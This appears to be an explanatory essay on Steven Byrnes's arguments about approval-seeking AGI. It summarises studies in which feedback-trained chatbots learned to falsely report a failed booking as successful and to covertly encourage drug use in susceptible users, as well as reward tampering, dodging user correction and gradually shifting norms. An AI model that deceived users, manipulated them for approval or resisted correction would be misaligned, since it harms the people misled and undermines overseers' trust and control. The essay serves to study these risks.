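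Sycophancy and brainwashing both induce approval, but Hugh would presumably change his mind if he learned that the AGI had written the plan to charm him, while brainwashed admirers might not. The pessimist in Byrnes's debate adds that a superhuman AI might alter human brains so that people could feel far more intense adulation than anyone can now.

### Models that learned to manipulate users

Experimental evidence supports the first half of Byrnes's argument. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings.

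Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. The researchers made a small proportion of users give good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

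An invented example shows why training rewards this. Suppose honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement earns one from 90% of susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, then:

honest with everyone: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8%

encouraging only the susceptible: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%

The gain is tiny, but as long as the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it loses no approval from ordinary users. A developer looking only at average satisfaction would see a small improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too, because the trained chatbots scored about the same as before.

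Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved test scores but did little to change the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about its success but put more effort into talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it would be risky to read a hidden motive into these justifications.

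The ratings in this experiment came from simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give ratings like these, which seems likely. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback produced models that misled real people about whether their answers were correct.

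Two later studies, also with simulated people, found milder or broader versions of the effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), training on user feedback raised a model's rate of deception from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of the users were biased, and to 33.5% when 50% were. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. In elections, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. These are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low base, but they occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

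None of this tests the claim that pursuing eventual approval leads to brainwashing, so for now that claim rests on reasoning alone. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on conversations of one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible.

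### How these models differ from the imagined AGI

Some of the chatbots' answers in these experiments happened to be manipulative, and training reinforced the ones that earned good ratings. A language model can acquire manipulative habits this way without caring about ratings or what anyone thinks of it, and these chatbots probably weren't trying to win approval.

Byrnes's brain-like AGI, by contrast, should come to want Hugh's approval for its own sake and plan how to get it. It would also keep learning while it worked, whereas these models learned only during training. The experimenters had set up opportunities for the models to cheat, but the AGI might have to find its own.

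These differences make the AGI harder to predict from the experiments. Training can strengthen a chatbot's manipulative habit only after the chatbot has tried manipulation, so developers can at least search the training conversations for it. An AGI that plans could think of forging Hugh's face or changing his mind without having tried either. But it could also foresee the result and decide that it didn't want a forged smile.

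## What might make such an AGI reject counterfeit approval

Whether an AGI forges Hugh's smile depends on how it scores a future full of forged smiles. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that score low. Some should work well against empty cues, but ruling out the manipulation of real people is much harder.

### Judging plans by present goals

Suppose the AGI considers rewriting its reward function so that it always gives the maximum. The plan looks perfect if the AGI judges it by the reward it would then receive. But if the AGI judges the plan by its present reward function, it has no incentive to go ahead, because Hugh would be no more pleased than he is now. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the researcher Abram Demski calls the temptation to rewrite the function the "easy problem of wireheading". (Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did when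 scientists let them press a button connected to an electrode in their brains.)

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works through this idea in a simple grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

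A standard agent changes the reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present goals has no reason to use the tiles, but its behaviour depends on what it assumes about its future goals. If it takes into account that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its goals will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

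An AGI that judged plans by its present goals would leave its reward function alone, but it might also stop Hugh from fixing a real mistake. If it ignored future changes to its goals, it would have no reason to stop him, but it would also do nothing to protect those goals from accidents.

The argument also assumes that nobody else reacts to the contents of the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might otherwise change its goals to convince others that it will cooperate. If Hugh could read the code of an AGI that wants approval, the AGI might change its goals to ones he would like better.

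Even so, an AGI whose present reward function scores smiles would find forged smiles attractive. It would rate a future full of them very highly by its present standards, and it could bring about that future without changing the code.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of cues

The remedy for forged smiles is to base the reward on the agent's model of the world, not directly on its observations. Everitt and colleagues call this a belief-based reward and credit the idea to Bill Hibbard, who proposed it in 2012. The camera then matters only because it helps keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

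In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only a few nearby tiles and gets a reward for each diamond it can see in the goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The standard agent covers its view with fakes and walks to the goal. With a belief-based reward, the fakes earn nothing as long as the agent's model keeps track of where the real diamonds are. Tracking them is useful because the agent may later remove the fakes and see the real diamonds again.

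Similarly, an AGI that holds a generated video of Hugh up to its own camera knows where the video came from. Its estimate of Hugh's mood shouldn't change, so neither should its reward. This would also deal with the delusion box, as long as the agent knew it was using one.

The AGI might still try to deceive itself, perhaps by editing its memory so that it believed Hugh was delighted. Judging plans by its present goals helps prevent this, because the AGI would decide with its present, accurate beliefs and could foresee that the real Hugh would be no happier. In Byrnes's analogy, a villain threatens to blow up the moon, and someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond by making himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A reader replied that humans deceive themselves like this all the time.

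In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he cares about his health and his family, and he can foresee that the drug would stop him caring about them. Such foresight evidently isn't always enough, since many people have it and become addicted anyway.

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. Learning to predict observations pushes a model to represent Hugh's real opinion only if that opinion sometimes affects those observations. If Hugh only pretends to be pleased, he may reveal this later by using the AGI less. But if he is polite enough never to show it, the AGI may never learn to tell his politeness from esteem. Belief-based rewards therefore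 protect the AGI less well against insincere cues than against empty ones.

### A worked comparison

An illustration with invented numbers shows what a belief-based reward would and wouldn't change. Suppose real approval is worth 10 to the AGI, and it has three plans. It can earn approval by doing good work, which costs 5 in effort and succeeds 70% of the time. It can run a simulated crowd that always cheers, which costs 1 and has a 2% chance of containing a mind. Or it can manipulate real people into approving, which costs 3 and works 95% of the time. The value of each plan is:

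value = 10 × (chance of getting what the reward function counts) − cost

A cue-based reward counts any cheering. A belief-based one counts approval only to the extent that the AGI believes somebody feels it.

| Plan | Value with a cue-based reward | Value with a belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Earn approval | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Simulate a crowd | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |
| Manipulate people | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |

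The crowd drops from the best plan to the worst, but manipulation still beats honest work by 4.5 because the manipulated people really do approve.

The protection against simulated crowds also depends on how likely the AGI thinks it is that a crowd contains a mind. If it put the chance above 30%, it would again prefer simulating a crowd to honest work. It might come to that estimate by building a more detailed simulation, or by too readily believing that programs have feelings.

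People could try to change the other numbers. Close monitoring might raise the cost of manipulation above 7.5, which would make honest work the better plan. But that cost presumably falls as an AGI becomes more capable, so monitoring would have to keep improving.

Making the AGI cautious wouldn't obviously help either. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested training AIs to prefer a small but certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. In this example, though, manipulation is the less risky choice, because it succeeds more often than honest work. Byrnes replied that if people might reject good advice, a cautious AI has a reason to give them advice they are sure to like. The reader answered that people could let the AI act without their approval, but Byrnes said such an AI would already be out of control.

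### Asking a Hugh whom nobody has manipulated

To make manipulation unattractive, the reward would have to depend on more than Hugh's eventual approval. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes an idea that Demski drew from the work of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function won't want to rewrite that function. By analogy, an agent that judges plans by what Hugh thinks of them *now* won't want to brainwash him, because the plan would horrify him.

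Hugh can't inspect every plan. On an ordinary day, a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and Hugh might not understand an AGI's plans anyway. So the AGI would need a learned imitation of Hugh, and its plans could go wrong wherever the imitation differed from him. The imitation would also share his ignorance. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. Hugh has no opinion about these, so an accurate imitation wouldn't either.

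Everitt and colleagues analyse a related design for agents whose reward function comes from human feedback. The agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting quietly beside the user. It then pursues whatever that feedback would have rewarded. The agent gains nothing by changing the real user's mind, because its goal depends on the predicted feedback of a user it never influenced.

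This could reverse the ranking in the example. If an uninfluenced Hugh would approve of the manipulation's result only 10% of the time, the plan would be worth 1 − 3 = −2, and honest work would rank higher.

The design has its own problems. The agent still has an incentive to find out what the uninfluenced user would say, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcibly interrogate people. It may also ignore a user's correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. And since the uninfluenced user has learned nothing from the AGI, he can't be impressed by a discovery that the AGI has truthfully explained to the real user. It is hard to rule out manipulation this way without also ruling out some honest persuasion.

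### Reactions that lag behind beliefs

Belief-based rewards work only if the reward changes along with the belief, and in people it often doesn't. Byrnes imagines sitting on a sealed, opaque box with a giant spider inside. Even if he is certain that the spider can't get out, he won't immediately calm down.

He explains this the same way he explains the social feelings that come from just thinking about someone. A circuit that has learned to predict a reaction can also trigger it. If the thought of a spider is enough to cause fear, the brain gets no separate signal that fear of garden spiders is unwarranted. The fear may last through thousands of harmless encounters, though carefully designed exposure therapy can help.

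Byrnes uses the spider to explain why people feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. An AGI with the same kind of lag might be reluctant to deceive Hugh long after it had worked out how to do so safely. But the lag could also make counterfeits attractive. If a smiling face had come with real approval thousands of times, a forged smile might still feel good to an AGI that knew it was forged, much as people in experiments enjoyed praise they knew was meaningless.

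The effect wouldn't have to be large. In the worked example, suppose that a share *w* of the reward responds to the cheering and the rest to the belief. The simulated crowd is then worth:

9 × *w* − 0.8 × (1 − *w*) = 9.8 × *w* − 0.8

This exceeds the value of honest work once *w* passes about 29%, so an AGI could prefer a crowd it knew was fake.

### The updating dilemma

Programmers could retrain the reaction whenever it goes wrong, but Byrnes thinks that creates a different problem. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) divides a brain-like AGI's learning into two processes. One learns facts without changing desires, as when somebody hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses rewards to adjust what feels good or bad. Switching off the first would cripple the AGI, but programmers could pause the second.

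Byrnes calls the choice the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose the AGI has a detector for Hugh's pleasure, which learns from software that recognises happy faces and voices. Once somebody can make perfect fakes, the software will label them as pleasure, and a detector that is still learning will learn to respond to them. An AGI that at first cared only about the real Hugh could gradually come to want fake videos too.

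If the detector stops learning, it can't pick up that taste, but it may lose its meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model might record 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the earlier model would then encourage the opposite of what its programmers wanted, so if the fact were that Hugh is pleased, the AGI would try to annoy him.

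Most changes would be less clear-cut. An AGI might have to decide whether a digital copy of Hugh counts as Hugh, or whether he is really pleased if a brain implant has made him cheerful. A detector trained on an ordinary man in a laboratory couldn't reliably classify either case. Byrnes thinks a person would consult their social instincts repeatedly until they reached a view, while an AGI without such instincts might make blatant mistakes. One reader doubted this, arguing that large language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes argues that most such cases aren't truly unfamiliar to the models, since the internet is full of science fiction.

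The AGI might avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Similarly, an AGI that wanted the real Hugh's approval might refuse even to try a forged smile, because it might come to like it. This is probably the most direct way an AGI could choose to reject counterfeits. But an AGI with bad goals could use the same foresight to avoid any experience that might improve those goals.

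Evolution seems to have found a compromise for people. Byrnes suggests that the brain's detector for other people learns only when somebody is physically present, but still responds when nobody is there. To illustrate this, he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a series of deals that nobody else will ever know about. On the first day, he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his wife a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI whose reward depended only on what its trainers could observe would learn that such deals increased its reward.

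Byrnes later decided that he had overemphasized the pause in learning, which by itself produces phobias and caution but not kindness. A reader also questioned how reliable human compassion is, noting that people tolerated slavery for most of history while seeing the suffering every day. The compromise also may not transfer well to an AGI, because the AGI would need some way to detect whether a person is present, and a forged face could fool that too.

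If he has to choose, Byrnes leans towards letting the reactions keep learning, mostly because that is how people already live. He hopes the AGI would use its foresight to preserve the values it cares about, and that it could help with the problem before new technology changed the world too much. He admits that philosophical reflection alone, without any new technology, might disrupt its concepts. One reader warned that there may be no good middle ground, because an AGI can have both problems at once.

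### Pride as a safeguard

Pride might make an AGI reject manipulation as well as empty cues. Byrnes imagines a man called Alex, who admires Hugh and knows that Hugh values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick might well impress Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan and immediately feels bad. Alex's imagined Hugh serves roughly the same purpose as the learned imitation that Christiano's idea requires.

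In the worked example, manipulation scores 4.5 higher than honest work. The AGI would choose honest work if merely considering the manipulation made it imagine disapproval that outweighed this advantage. The imagined disapproval would be just as strong however likely the manipulation was to succeed. Byrnes doesn't claim that this disapproval always decides the matter, and he notes that Alex might go ahead anyway for other reasons.

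A less flattering explanation is that Alex is afraid of getting caught. The pessimist in Byrnes's imagined debate takes this view, noting that when Byrnes himself is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superhuman AI could make plans so safe that the idea of getting caught would be incoherent to it.

The difference matters a great deal as an AGI grows more capable. Suppose the AGI would lose 50 if its manipulation were discovered. With a 10% chance of discovery, manipulation is worth 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, and honest work is slightly better. If the AGI reduces the chance to 1%, manipulation is worth 6, which is much better than honest work. An AGI with an aversion to manipulating people, equal to a loss of 5 whether or not it was discovered, would choose honest work in both cases.

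The optimist replies that fear of getting caught doesn't fit the rest of Byrnes's behaviour. Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily contradict someone in public who is sure to think less of him for it, if he is confident he is right. He seems to care about being honest and correct, not about avoiding disapproval. Some people also live by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. It would make no sense to brainwash the cartoon character, because it doesn't exist.

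This is one person's introspection, and a reader suggested another interpretation. Someone who is confident of being right may also expect everyone else to eventually agree, in which case he is still working for their future approval.

The pessimist's better argument is that pride may need occasional contact with reality. People's judgment and behavior tend to deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for some thirty years, but one politician is weak evidence, and he still had to deal with people he didn't control. The optimist also hopes that programmers could change the AGI so that it doesn't need this contact. The pessimist doubts it because of the updating dilemma. The AGI needs real people who can catch it deceiving them to correct its idea of what they would admire,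 but contact with them can also teach it which deceptions work.

Another worry is that the AGI could keep its pride and change what counts as manipulation. Byrnes's pessimist describes an AI that wants to follow social norms but also has a goal they forbid, so it gradually shifts the norms until they permit it. An approval-driven AGI might teach people to accept a little more pressure each year, without doing anything it was ashamed of at the time. The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and could disapprove of it. Byrnes considers this failure possible but not inevitable.

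He concludes that some pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

### Where the pride comes from

Byrnes distinguishes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends and heroes might admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to be like them. Or he might simply love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being someone they would approve of.

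Byrnes calls the first route "person-first" and distrusts it for an AGI because seeming admirable would be easier for it than being admirable. Programmers could try to stop further changes to the AGI while its motives were still good, but Byrnes doubts that the good motives would come first.

Byrnes prefers the route that starts from the agent's own interests. An AGI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. It would want to tell Hugh the truth even when he would rather hear something else. Byrnes explains his own concern for honesty this way, and half-jokingly asks whether he likes the idea because the AGI would resemble him. He thinks familiarity is part of the appeal, but adds that following a human pattern lets researchers draw on human experience to anticipate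 problems.

An AGI like this would have less to gain from faking approval, because it would enjoy the work for its own sake. But it might misjudge what people feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care, and starts to walk away. The boy beams and thanks him. The boy's own excitement seems to spill over into his sense of what the adult feels. Byrnes thinks a similar spillover may help turn a private interest into pride.

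If so, this kind of pride depends partly on approval that nobody feels. Byrnes used to attribute the spillover to a mistaken belief that other people share one's interests, which a very intelligent AGI would presumably correct. He now suspects that it comes from crosstalk between thoughts and might therefore last, though he is unsure how it works. A lasting spillover would make the AGI's honesty more robust, but it could also make the AGI slow to notice when people were right to disapprove of it.

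One reader objected that they couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by imagined approval, and thought people in those fields mostly wanted the approval of living colleagues. The same reader pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it. They also suggested that people may behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, and a superhuman AGI wouldn't have that limit. Another reader worried that many copies of an AGI might seek one another's approval instead of ours, and let their values drift together.

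Byrnes replied that he was less interested in what people mainly do than in what a brain *can* do. If a few people sometimes act on their principles even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that everyone they care about will despise them for it, some mechanism makes that possible. Programmers might be able to copy it. This is a fair answer to the claim that such people are rare, but it doesn't solve the problem of drift.

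Byrnes's plan keeps some real feedback. The AGI would still talk to people and want their approval, because it is supposed to share its insights with them and because wanting real approval can encourage things like respect for democratic fairness. But the more the AGI wants approval from real people, the more it stands to gain by manipulating them. Byrnes expects to have to balance this desire against the AGI's own love of truth, and he doesn't yet know how. He expects the truth-seeking AGI, his favourite plan, to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem even worse.
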